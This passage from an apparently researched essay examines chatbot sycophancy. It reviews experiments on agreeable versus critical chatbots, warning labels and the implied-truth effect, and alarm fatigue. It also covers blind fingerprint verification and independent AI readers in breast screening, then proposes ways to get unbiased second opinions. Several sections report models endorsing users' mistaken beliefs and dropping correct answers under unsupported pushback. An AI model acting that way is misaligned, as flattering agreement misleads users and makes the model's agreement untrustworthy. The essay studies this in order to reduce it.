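This comparison covers only first replies and measures which reasons a model mentions. A model could present both sides of a decision fairly and still help someone write a note based on a false premise. The results suggest that the baseline chatbot wasn't unusually balanced, but they don't show how often any of these models would endorse a mistake like the analyst's.

### Why the results differ

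Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann's results support different conclusions depending on which groups are compared. Sycophancy looks harmful when their two chatbots are compared, because the more sycophantic one eliminated nearly all of the 0.22 standard deviations of convergence, but it appears to have no effect when that chatbot is compared with no chatbot.

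| Experiment | What the agreeable chatbot was compared with | Main outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batista and Griffiths | Chatbots that gave random or contrary examples | Finding the rule, confidence |
| Bo and colleagues | A chatbot that corrected misconceptions | Code performance, overreliance, knowledge |
| The *Science* study | Replies that criticised the user | Conviction, willingness to make repairs, trust |
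| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Neutral and challenging chatbots, no chatbot | Certainty, satisfaction with relationships |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot, a more sycophantic chatbot | Decisions, accuracy, confidence |

Comparing an agreeable chatbot with a critical or corrective one shows what people lose when a developer chooses agreement over criticism. Finding out whether they should have asked a chatbot at all requires a comparison with no chatbot, because an agreeable chatbot can be worse than a critical one and still be better than none.

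The effect of agreement also depends on what information the chatbot has. In the number puzzle, it could only offer more examples, so if it picked them to suit the user's guess, she learned nothing that could correct her. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, it could explain how to work out a tax bill, which helped users whichever answer they favored. The analyst's case is closer to the number puzzle, because her chatbot had plenty of general information about prices and customers but none about when her orders fell.

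The strength of people's opinions differed too. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had only just read about each problem when they chose a leaning, and many of their tasks had no correct answer, whereas the analyst was sure of something false. The study's accuracy result combines participants who leaned the right way with those who leaned the wrong way, so it doesn't show how well the chatbot corrected those who were wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann also say that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters closer to people's identities, such as politics and conflicts between groups.

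Findings about which chatbots people prefer also seem to conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots on a personal problem, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the baseline one, which was already agreeable. People may like some agreement without wanting as much as possible, especially when they can earn money by being right.

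Agreement can change a person's confidence without changing her answer. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, therefore measured separately whether people switched sides and how much their conviction shifted.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the baseline chatbot made people more confident in their final decision, but didn't make people who leaned opposite ways more certain that their own side was right. The analyst might likewise become more confident in her note because the chatbot had improved it, or because she had become surer of her theory. Only becoming surer of her theory would give her less reason to open the log.

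### From confidence to checking

None of these researchers set out to measure whether people check less after a chatbot agrees with them. Confidence is a poor substitute, because whether a change in confidence should affect checking depends on where it starts. If an uncaught error is ten times as bad as having to check, a user should check whenever she is less than 90% sure. A rise from 60% to 80% should still leave her checking, but a rise from 85% to 95%, half as large, should lead her to skip the check. The average change in a group's confidence doesn't show how many people crossed the threshold, and real users don't follow such a precise rule.

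Changes in belief and choice are also a poor substitute for measuring checking directly, since people can keep an opinion after checking it or change it without checking.

The closest measure comes from another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. They asked 592 people to name someone they would normally go to for advice, then had them discuss a personal problem with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. Those with the agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough. The difference was small, in that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the agreeable chatbot would have had the stronger feeling about 57% of the time.

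A friend's opinion counts as a check because it doesn't come from the model. An agreeable chatbot may discourage this check by making a person feel finished with a problem before she talks to a friend. But the researchers measured only how people felt, not whether they went on to talk to the friend. In the three-week study, people with the agreeable chatbot spent about as much time with others as people with the neutral one did. This is somewhat reassuring, although they may not have mentioned the problem during that time.

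Researchers have recorded users' checks in other experiments, but they didn't vary whether the AI agreed with the user. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions and could consult other sources. Those with access to an AI checked facts less and gave fewer correct answers than those without it. This suggests that an AI's answer can replace some checking, but it doesn't show whether people check less when the AI agrees with them than when it disagrees. The study also relied on participants to report whether they had used another source.

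Yazan and colleagues logged page visits and compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Participants agreed with the warm chatbot more often when it was wrong. But the researchers varied the chatbot's tone and did not ask participants for their own answers before showing them the chatbot's, so they couldn't tell when it had confirmed a mistake and when it had introduced one.

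An experiment that combined these methods would not need to be unusually large. Suppose 40% of mistaken users check when a chatbot is neutral and 30% check when it agrees with them. Researchers would need about 350 mistaken answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If participants get 30% of questions wrong, each group would need about 1,200 answers, which 200 people could provide by answering six questions each.

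The number of participants actually needed would be higher. Some people always check and others never do, so six answers from one person provide less information than six answers from different people. But even with three groups and twice as many people in each, the experiment would need about 1,200 participants, fewer than Conlon and Schwardmann recruited.

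## Whether models should flag disagreement more loudly than agreement

If many people check an answer mainly when it contradicts them, developers could make contradictions easier to notice. A chatbot could put its disagreement in the first sentence or in a coloured box, and leave its agreement in ordinary text. Spell-checkers do something similar when they underline suspected errors and leave other words unmarked. Louder disagreement would probably help users catch more of their mistakes. But it wouldn't help them catch the mistakes a chatbot agrees with, and it may even make those look as if they had passed a check.

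### What louder disagreement can add

Suppose the analyst's chatbot calls her theory insightful, drafts the note and the discount offer, and adds at the very end that it might be worth confirming that orders fell after 15 March. That is the right thing to check, but she has already copied the note and closed the window without reading that far. In the diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, people revised nearly half of their diagnoses after a contradiction, but people can only do this when they notice the contradiction.

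The yes/no model gives an idea of what greater prominence could be worth. With the same user and chatbot as before (right 70% and 90% of the time), the chatbot has a correct objection to what she believes in 27 answers out of 100, and it voices a share 1 − s of these objections. Let v be the chance that she checks after a voiced disagreement. If she never checks an agreement, and a check always reveals the truth, then

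share of all answers in which she catches her own mistake = 0.27(1 − s)v

She is wrong in 30% of her answers, so dividing by 0.3 gives the share of her mistakes that she catches.

| Sycophancy (s) | Disagreements she checks (v) | Share of her mistakes caught | Checks per 100 questions | Chance that she is wrong, given agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60% | 27% | 10.2 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 40.5% | 15.3 | 20% |
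| 0.5 | 100% | 45% | 17 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 40.5% | 15.3 | 13% |
| 0 | 60% | 54% | 20.4 | 4.5% |

At a sycophancy level of s = 0.5, making disagreement prominent enough that the user checks 90% of it instead of 60% raises the share of mistakes she catches from 27% to 40.5%. Halving the sycophancy without changing the prominence has the same effect for the same number of checks. Unlike louder disagreement, halving the sycophancy also makes the chatbot's agreement more trustworthy.

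Flagging disagreement more loudly also has less potential benefit than making the chatbot independent. At s = 0.5, she would catch only 45% of her mistakes even if she checked every disagreement, because the chatbot would not voice its objections to the rest. She would catch more with an independent chatbot, even if she ignored 40% of its objections. In the original story, the analyst's chatbot raised no objections, so displaying them in a coloured box would have made no difference.

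(The calculation leaves out users who simply accept a correction. That would fix many of their mistakes too, but they would also adopt the chatbot's errors.)

### Blunt and gentle corrections

It is less clear how much the wording of a disagreement affects whether people act on it. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021) reports an experiment with 2,228 people who had said they would share a false news story. Each received a correction that was direct or hedged, with a simple or detailed explanation. Neither difference had much effect on whether people replied to the correction or accepted it. People who scored higher on analytic and open-minded thinking were more accepting of the correction, whatever its style.

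This is some evidence against flagging disagreement more loudly, but each correction in that experiment was a separate message about one story. A hedged correction is easy to recognise as a correction when it arrives by itself. The analyst received one after a page of praise and a finished draft, a situation the experiment did not test.

Naveed and Fain compared styles of disagreement within longer conversations. They instructed one persona to judge claims on their merits and point out problems directly but respectfully, and another to acknowledge the user's view first, avoid direct criticism and disagree very gently. In the policy discussions, participants rated the direct persona about 0.7 points less respectful than the gentle one on a five-point scale, and about 0.5 points less satisfying. People's confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with the direct persona, 7.0%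 with the gentle one and 3.6% with the unmodified model, although the overall difference between personas narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

In the email task, people who got direct feedback added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with about seven for people who got gentle feedback. Directness seems to have prompted more revision, but the final emails were no better. The emails were complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbour, and many participants may have written good ones without help.

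Naveed and Fain can't tell whether participants disliked the direct persona's tone or its disagreement, because the gentle persona also disagreed less. When a simulated user kept pushing back on factual questions, the gentle persona ended with the right answer 44.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model and 81.9% for the direct persona. The gentle persona also accepted the user's framing of personal situations in 59% of its replies, compared with 20% for the direct persona.

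In the yes/no model, s and v are separate settings, but a developer's instruction to a real model may change both. Asking a model to disagree more gently can make it disagree less often, and asking for firmer disagreement may make it disagree more often, including when the user is right.

Tone alone may affect checking less than one would expect. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a warm tone did not change how often participants verified the chatbot's answers.

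Warning labels on social media are much more conspicuous than a sentence in a chat. According to MIT Sloan, Martel and Rand found that these labels reduced people's belief in false headlines and their willingness to share them, even among the quarter of participants who trusted fact-checkers least. People may therefore respond to a clear flag from a source they say they distrust, and this could include sceptical users of chatbots.

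### When a missing flag looks like approval

Conspicuous flags have a drawback because people also draw conclusions from their absence. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines and asked them to rate each one's accuracy. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed them. The notice lowered a headline's rating by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this group also rated headlines without a notice, both true and false, about 0.01 higher than participants who saw no notices. When the researchers asked some of them what a missing notice meant, about a fifth said that someone had checked the headline and verified it.

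These effects are small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the notice. In a second study, with 1,568 people, the researchers stamped "FALSE" in red across three-quarters of the false headlines and asked whether participants would consider sharing each one. Without any stamps, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. With the stamps, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines but 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines. The louder warning probably worked better, but its side effect was also larger.

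The participants had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more. Each saw 16 false and 16 true headlines, and 12 of the false ones carried a stamp. Only four of the 20 unstamped headlines were false, or 20%, compared with 50% of all the headlines. Trusting the unstamped headlines more was therefore right on average, even though it misled participants about those four. Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that a rational reader will always make some inference of this kind, whatever she believed beforehand and however reliable she thinks the fact-checkers are.

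For a third group, the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines. This left four false and four true headlines without a stamp, so a missing stamp was no longer a reason to trust a headline. The implied truth effect disappeared, and even reversed slightly.

A chatbot's user can draw the same inference, because a single message often contains several claims. Suppose the analyst had also misstated the number of lapsed customers, and the chatbot had highlighted this in red. She could reasonably conclude that it had checked her whole message for mistakes and found none in her explanation of the fall in sales, so the flag on the number would have strengthened her belief about the price.

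Flags do more good than harm only if they cover enough mistakes. In the second study, a stamp reduced the sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, and a missing stamp increased it by 6.4 points. With effects of that size, stamps reduce total sharing of false headlines only if they cover more than about 32% of those headlines. In the yes/no model, the chatbot objects to 45% of the user's mistakes at s = 0.5, but only 22.5% at s = 0.75. If flags affected chatbot users in the same proportions, loud disagreement would help overall at s = 0.5 but do harm overall at s = 0.75.

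This is only a rough guide, because people who know that a chatbot flags few mistakes should conclude less from a missing flag, and deciding to share a headline is quite different from deciding to check a belief. Louder flags would also do less harm to users who already check only when the chatbot disagrees, since they can't check agreements any less, though they can still become surer of the mistakes it left unflagged. Most of the extra harm would fall on people who check some of the answers they agree with and might stop.

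### Later studies of labels

Researchers have since found similar effects with labels on AI-generated pictures. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or altered images. Some participants saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels lowered people's belief in the events shown in those pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised belief in the unlabelled pictures by about 0.02.

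That increase was statistically significant for the genuine photographs (0.024) but not for the unlabelled AI images (0.011). People may therefore have gained trust mostly in the genuine photographs, although the study was too small to establish a difference between the two. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 people in total. Partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe claims that accompanied AI images, even when the claims were true.

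When other pictures carried AI labels, participants in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found false claims beside an unlabelled photograph more credible. The labels showed only whether a picture was AI-generated, and a genuine photograph can appear beside a false claim, so a missing label was no evidence for the claim. Chatbot users could easily make the same mistake, for example by taking a model's silence about their arithmetic as support for their explanation.

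The same work cites research by Hoes and colleagues in which measures against misinformation also made people more suspicious of accurate information. Some caution about a chatbot's agreement might help, but general suspicion would also lead people to reject accurate corrections.

### Writers who trusted their spell-checker

The headline studies measured beliefs and intentions. A 2005 experiment by Galletta and colleagues measured the mistakes people left in a document. Sixty-five students edited a business letter in Microsoft Word, some with the spelling and grammar checker on and others with it off. The letter contained five errors that the software marked, five that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five correct passages that it marked as errors.

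The checker helped people fix the errors it marked, especially students with lower scores on a standardised verbal test. But stronger writers who used it left in about twice as many of the errors it missed as strong writers who worked without it, and did no better than the weaker writers. Both groups also spoiled more of the correct passages when the checker marked them.

As in the aircraft simulator, the machine's silence led people to miss things they would otherwise have caught, but here it most harmed those who least needed the machine. Unlike a sycophantic chatbot's, the checker's silence did not depend on what the writers believed.

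Galletta and colleagues thought the stronger writers had become lazy. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, suggest instead that a good writer who hesitates over "role-out" takes the missing underline as confirmation that it is correct, while a weaker writer is unaffected because they never doubted the word. They cite a similar pattern in mammography research, where computer prompts made only the more skilled readers worse at detecting difficult cancers.

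If this is right, the harm from loud disagreement could come when a user has a small doubt. The analyst might have wondered briefly whether anything else had changed in March. If she was used to the chatbot objecting loudly to her errors, the lack of an objection could have been enough to stop her wondering.

### Alarms and false alarms

Engineers have studied the same problem with alarms in cockpits, cars and hospitals. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert goes off, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is none. In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on how often the alerts are right, and reliance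 only on how often there is in fact no hazard when no alert goes off.

In the yes/no model, sycophancy makes the chatbot's agreement less reliable but leaves its objections just as likely to be right. The user should therefore comply with objections as readily as before but rely less on agreement. Louder disagreement encourages her to comply, but it gives her no reason to rely less on agreement, and the studies of labels suggest she may rely on it more.

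People do not keep compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (assuming all is well without one) as separate as Meyer's analysis recommends. In experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), missed alarms reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both. Users may therefore pay less attention to a chatbot's good objections if it often objects without good reason. If they also trusted its agreement less, they could become a little more careful, but needless objections are a poor way to achieve this.

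Hospitals have a version of this problem called alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alarms because so many are unnecessary. Gadala and colleagues report growing recognition that false alarms from patient monitors are a major cause of dangerous errors. They compare the problem to a smoke alarm that reacts to the faintest trace of smoke. The alarm itself misses fewer fires, but people in the building learn to ignore it, which can raise the overall risk.

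False alarms can also draw attention away from whatever isn't flagged. Gadala and colleagues cite a mammography study by Zheng and colleagues (2001) in which a higher rate of false prompts led readers to miss more signs of possible cancer in the areas without prompts. A user who spends five minutes refuting a needless objection to one sentence may likewise have less patience for the rest of the reply. More than half of the contrary chatbot's contradictions were unjustified, so its users would probably tire of red boxes quickly.

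One option is to let users choose how readily a chatbot interrupts them. In Gadala and colleagues' experiment, 47 people edited passages with a simulated spell-checker that was set to be more or less sensitive. The better setting depended on the person's ability and the difficulty of the passage. The more sensitive setting reduced errors by 30% when the better editors worked on easier passages. But participants weren't significantly more likely to prefer the setting they did better with. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, people adjusted an alarm's threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. A user who finds objections annoying might choose to see fewer of them when they would help her most.

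### Disagreement that starts from the user's values

The low ratings for the direct persona suggest that people dislike blunt disagreement, but they may welcome some kinds of disagreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma, and participants chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

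If someone valued caring for others over achievement, the researchers assumed that her values favoured going to the party. The first advisor told her to go because being there would show that she cares. The second told her to go because it would strengthen her reputation. The third told her to stay home because caring for a friend over the long term also means not overextending herself. Participants chose the third kind of advisor, which shared their values but opposed the decision those values favoured, 40% of the time. They chose the first kind, which matched both their values and the decision, 31% of the time, and the second kind, which matched only the decision, 29% of the time.

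Two of the three advisors recommended the favoured decision, and together they received 60% of the choices. The opposing advisor received the other 40%, modestly more than the 33% expected from random choice. It may also have stood out as the only one with a different recommendation.

Park and colleagues never asked participants what they would do. They inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire, but someone who values caring for others may still have wanted to stay home, in which case the "opposing" advisor agreed with them. Participants also chose between replies to someone else's dilemma, not to a mistake of their own, and none of the dilemmas had a correct answer.

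The preference faded, leaving no clear favourite, when participants chose advisors for new tasks, such as drafting a message or screening job applicants, without seeing how the advisors would respond. Participants chose no advisor 12% of the time when the advisor would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act on their behalf. People may like to hear a different view while they still make the decision themselves.

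This suggests that a model can make disagreement prominent without being harsh by beginning with what the user wants. The analyst wanted her customers back, so a chatbot could have told her in its first sentence that a discount would bring them back only if they had left because of price, and that the daily orders would show whether they had. Neither Park and colleagues nor Naveed and Fain tested whether beginning this way would lead more people to check.

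### Giving agreement and disagreement equal prominence

Loud disagreement causes trouble partly because it leaves agreement unmarked, so a chatbot could present both in the same way. Every reply that depends on a user's claim could begin with a short line stating whether the model agrees, disagrees or can't tell. The reply to the analyst would have begun with "can't tell", because the monthly totals don't show which came first. She would have had no reason to take a missing objection as agreement, just as readers had no reason to trust unstamped headlines once some carried a "TRUE" stamp.

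But the "TRUE" stamps in that study showed the result of a fact-check. An "agrees" line shows only the model's verdict, which at s = 0.5 would be wrong 20% of the time. Displaying it prominently could make unwarranted agreement look official. In the headline study, a "TRUE" stamp raised the share of true headlines that people would pass on from 40.9% to 46.0%, and a stamp on a false claim would presumably be persuasive too. Equal prominence therefore suits a model whose agreement doesn't depend on what the user believes, but it could make a sycophantic model more misleading.

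### Matching flags to the stakes

A chatbot could also decide what to flag based on how much a mistake would matter, whether or not it agrees with the user. The 10% threshold for checking assumes that an uncaught error is ten times as bad as having to check, so the threshold is lower when an error would do more harm.

| Harm from an error, compared with the effort of a check | Check if the risk is above | Independent agreement (4.5% risk) | Agreement at s = 0.5 (20% risk) | Disagreement (79% risk) |
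| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 50% | No flag | No flag | Flag |
| 10 times | 10% | No flag | Flag | Flag |
| 100 times | 1% | Flag | Flag | Flag |

When an error would be 100 times as bad as the trouble of checking, as it might be with the dose of a medicine, the user should check even if an independent chatbot agrees with her. When it would be only twice as bad, she should still check if the chatbot contradicts her, but a warning when it agrees would waste her time. Basing warnings on the stakes would spare people many trivial ones and would flag some agreement, which a policy of flagging only disagreement never does.

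The chatbot would need a good estimate of how likely the user is to be wrong. A sycophantic model influenced by the user's opinion may underestimate that likelihood, and would then omit both the objection and the flag. The chatbot would also need accurate information about the stakes, which the user's mistake can hide, as the analyst's did.

### Marking agreement itself

Alternatively, the model could say what its agreement is based on. It may have checked the user's claim against a document, found it plausible from general knowledge, or merely assumed it to get on with the task. These kinds of agreement look alike in most replies but deserve different amounts of trust.

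In the yes/no model at s = 0.5, the chatbot agrees with the user on 83 of 100 questions. In 17 of those, it has replaced its own answer with hers, and she is wrong in 13.5 of the 17. If the chatbot marked those 17 answers "taken from you, not checked" and she checked 60% of them, she would catch about eight more mistakes. She already catches 27% of her mistakes by checking disagreements, so the total would rise to 54%, the same as with an independent chatbot.

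This is the most the mark could achieve, because it assumes that the chatbot can detect exactly when it has deferred to her. If it marked all 83 agreements, the mark wouldn't show her which ones to check, and she would soon stop reading it, as people stop reading the standard notice that an AI can make mistakes. A false "checked" would be worse than no mark, because it would discourage a check she might otherwise have made.

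The mark would be more reliable if the product generated it from a record of what the model did, such as the files it opened and the calculations it ran. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tests something similar by linking the statements in a chatbot's data analysis to the steps behind them. People rated correct statements as more accurate when they had these links than when they had no explanation. In a second experiment, four of the ten statements contained errors. In some of these, the code had skipped a filter, so a figure supposedly about people aged 45 to 70 covered everyone. The sentence would look fine, but someone who followed the link could see that the step was missing.

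Links of this kind are most useful to people who open them, and they can't show a check that the model should have made but didn't. If the analyst's chatbot had searched for articles about price rises that drove customers away, "checked against five sources" would have been true but could still have been misleading. So the mark would have to show what the model checked as well as whether it checked anything.

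The model's caveat to the analyst could have been as short as "I have assumed that the price rise caused the fall, and I have seen only monthly totals." A model could write this without knowing the answer, and it would not irritate her much because it doesn't contradict her. For the same reason, someone who checks only when the model disagrees might pass over it. An experiment that compared independent and sycophantic chatbots could test this by adding a group whose chatbot agrees with their mistakes but marks the agreement as unchecked.

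## Second opinions that do not depend on the user's view

If a chatbot labels its agreement as unchecked, the user still has to do the checking. A second opinion from a source that doesn't know what she believes would protect her better, as would a routine that makes her look at the evidence even when the chatbot agrees. Fingerprint examiners and radiologists already use similar methods.

### Three examiners and one wrong fingerprint

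In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. The FBI attributed a fingerprint on a bag of detonators found near the scene to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and arrested him in May. He spent 14 days in custody before the FBI accepted that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, whom the Spanish police had identified.

Three FBI examiners had endorsed the match, and the second and third knew that a colleague had already made it. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes* (2006), a panel of seven fingerprint experts called the later examinations "tainted" by this knowledge. The third examiner, a unit chief, said that his high regard for the other two had biased his review. He also said that since taking over the unit in 2001 he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a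 verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. That record could reflect either careful first examiners or verifiers who always agree.

The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure. The second examiner declined to be interviewed and had left no notes. A court-appointed expert from outside the FBI also made the same mistake, because the two men's prints were unusually similar, with up to ten features in roughly matching positions. The FBI had found Mayfield by having a computer search a huge database for the closest prints, and such a search can easily produce a wrong match that fools several people. However, the outside expert was not blind either, though he had no colleagues at the FBI to please. He later described how the similarities shifted his mind "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he evidently knew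 what the FBI had concluded.

Seeing Mayfield's prints had also changed how the first examiner read the evidence. Five of the 15 features he matched to Mayfield's finger did not exist on the finger that left the print. They were blurred spots that he seems to have read as features only after seeing Mayfield's prints.

In April, before the arrest, the Spanish police laboratory reported that it did not agree with the match. The FBI laboratory told its investigators that it was "absolutely confident", without finding out why the Spanish examiners had doubts. The Inspector General thought the FBI laboratory should have asked for their reasons and given the prints to an examiner who had not yet committed to an answer. So a contradiction from an independent source won't always prompt a real check, especially among people who are proud of their skill.

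### Hiding the first answer

In blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded. But a verifier who only ever receives matches can guess the answer from being asked. An FBI review team therefore proposed mixing the real prints with decoys, and making up to a tenth of the blind packages contain no match. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses* (2006) went further and recommended slipping false matches into a small share of all verifications, chosen by someone other than the first examiner.

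The FBI found decoys too slow to prepare and settled on a simpler method, which the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General described in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). When an examiner reached a conclusion about only one print in a case, a second examiner repeated the work blind, whether the first had declared a match, ruled the person out or found the evidence inconclusive. This variety kept the blind verifiers from assuming a match. A supervisor chose them from a different team and gave them an unmarked photograph, since a screenshot from the computer search would have revealed the earlier result. Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess that result, which shows that the blinding worked but not how many errors it caught.

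The FBI also required first examiners to record what they saw in the crime-scene print before they looked at any suspect's prints. They had to mark anything they noticed afterwards on a second photograph. This guards against examiners reading features of a suspect's print into the crime-scene print, which is how the five imaginary features arose.

These rules apply even when nobody disagrees. A lone match goes to a blind verifier because a mistake there is especially likely and harmful. At the analyst's shop, an equivalent rule might require a colleague who hasn't heard the explanation for a fall in sales to look at the daily orders before anyone sends the explanation to management.

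### Breast screening with an AI reader

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and any case that either finds suspicious goes to a discussion, so an AI can fairly easily be added as an independent reader. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. None of the three readers could see what the others had decided. If any of them flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it with access to all the readings and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

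| First readers | Cases flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI led to slightly more cancers found and slightly fewer women recalled. The AI and the remaining radiologist disagreed more often than two radiologists would, but discussing those cases removed most of the extra false alarms.

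The AI had only the image to go on, so the radiologists' opinions could not influence it. Nor could the AI's opinion influence the radiologists, but it can when AI is used in other ways. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of 13 publications, also covers systems that mark up the image for the radiologist to see. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists who saw the AI's rating as they read were often misled when it was wrong.

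In the Swedish trial, the second opinions were independent only until radiologists discussed the flagged cases. They recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist. That works out to about one cancer found per 100 flags from the AI alone and one per 200 from a single radiologist. The radiologists dismissed a larger share of the AI's flags, even though these led to a cancer being found about twice as often. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were less inclined to recall a woman when they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious.

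A British study from 2026 re-examined the mammograms of 50,000 women whose later health was known. Google's AI replaced the second reader, and a human arbitrator settled disagreements. According to a summary by the Institut national du cancer (2026), the AI and a human reader together were not significantly worse than two human readers (within a margin of 5%), and the arbitrators corrected many of the AI's false alarms. But they also overruled the AI on some women whose cancers were found later. *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (Digital Health, 2026) reports that the AI and the human reader needed an arbitrator more often than two human readers did.

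Independent readers are most useful when they make different mistakes. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 women in Germany. Of the 115 cancers, the AI found ten that both radiologists had missed, but missed 13 that they had caught. It caught 13 of 14 lobular cancers, which are hard to see, while an average radiologist caught about half. Four of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Finding the ten extra cancers required discussing 861 more cases and recalling 149 more women.

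None of these systems triggers another review when all the readers agree that a mammogram is normal. In the Swedish trial, all three readers agreed on this for 49,579 women, or 89% of them. Some of these women may have had a cancer that every reader missed, and the researchers would learn of it only if it turned up later. A system that adds a review only when readers disagree misses the errors they share, just as a user who checks only when the AI disagrees misses the errors they share with the AI. Such shared errors are much less common when the readers are independent.

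### Asking a chatbot without telling it the answer

A chatbot user can do something similar by leaving her belief out of the question. In the tests of stated answers, wrong opinions changed Llama's answers to about a third of the questions it could otherwise answer reliably, so a user who asked those questions neutrally would have got the right answers. Qwen often went from "I'm not sure" to agreement once the user stated a mistaken belief, so neutral wording would have kept the "I'm not sure".

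Real questions are harder to make neutral. Attributing the theory to a colleague probably isn't enough, since Shapira and colleagues found signs that models give too much weight to claims in the prompt no matter who makes them. Dropping "I think" isn't enough either, because "How do price rises reduce sales?" still presupposes that they do.

The analyst could use decoys, as the FBI does. She could list several things that happened around March, such as the price rise, the software update and a change in advertising, and ask which of them could explain the fall and what data would distinguish between them. Her question wouldn't reveal which explanation was hers. The method works only if she thinks of the software update or the chatbot asks what else changed.

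The user could also let the model answer first and mention her view afterwards. Her view then can't influence the first answer, but it can still influence later ones. Llama gave in slightly more often to unsupported objections than to an opinion stated with the question, though Gemma hardly ever gave in to such objections. This order lets the user see when the model changes its answer. If it drops its first answer as soon as she objects without new evidence, she should trust that answer at least as much as the second.

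Starting a fresh session removes whatever the user has already said about their theory, provided the chatbot doesn't carry over memories from earlier conversations. Similarly, the Inspector General worried that the FBI's procedures might allow a verifier who disagreed to be "talked into" agreement, and recommended that a new examiner start over.

Switching to a different model can help with mistakes that only the first model makes, but it won't help much with sycophancy if she pastes in the same message. Even the best model family in the study by Wang and colleagues endorsed nearly half of users' wrong beliefs, so two chatbots given the same theory may well both endorse it. Their answers would look independent, much as the three FBI examiners' conclusions did.

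All of these methods work on mistakes that a chatbot would otherwise have endorsed. Making the chatbot disagree more forcefully would not help with these. But the methods require extra effort from the user, and the analyst had no reason to make it, because she was asking only for help with a note, not about the cause. A product could get a second opinion for her by having one copy of the model rewrite her request without the theory and a second copy answer the rewritten version without seeing the original. The chatbot could then compare that answer with her theory before drafting anything. The first copy would have to recognise that "sales fell because of the price rise" is a belief and not an established fact, and models often fail to do this when a mistake is buried in a task. Running the model two or more times also costs money and takes time, so a company might reserve this for requests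 with more at stake.

### What the chatbot loses by not knowing

A user's opinion can be good evidence, particularly if she is an expert. Suppose she is right 95% of the time, the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Whenever they disagree, she is more likely to be right. A chatbot designed only to give the most accurate answer would therefore agree with her every time if it were given her view and her record.

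| Per 100 questions | Chatbot knows her view and defers | Chatbot doesn't know her view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot's answers that are right | 95 | 90 |
| Times it agrees with her | 100 | 86 |
| Chance that she is wrong, given agreement | 5% | 0.6% |
| Her mistakes that it contradicts | 0 of 5 | 4.5 of 5 |
| Correct answers of hers that it contradicts | 0 | 9.5 |

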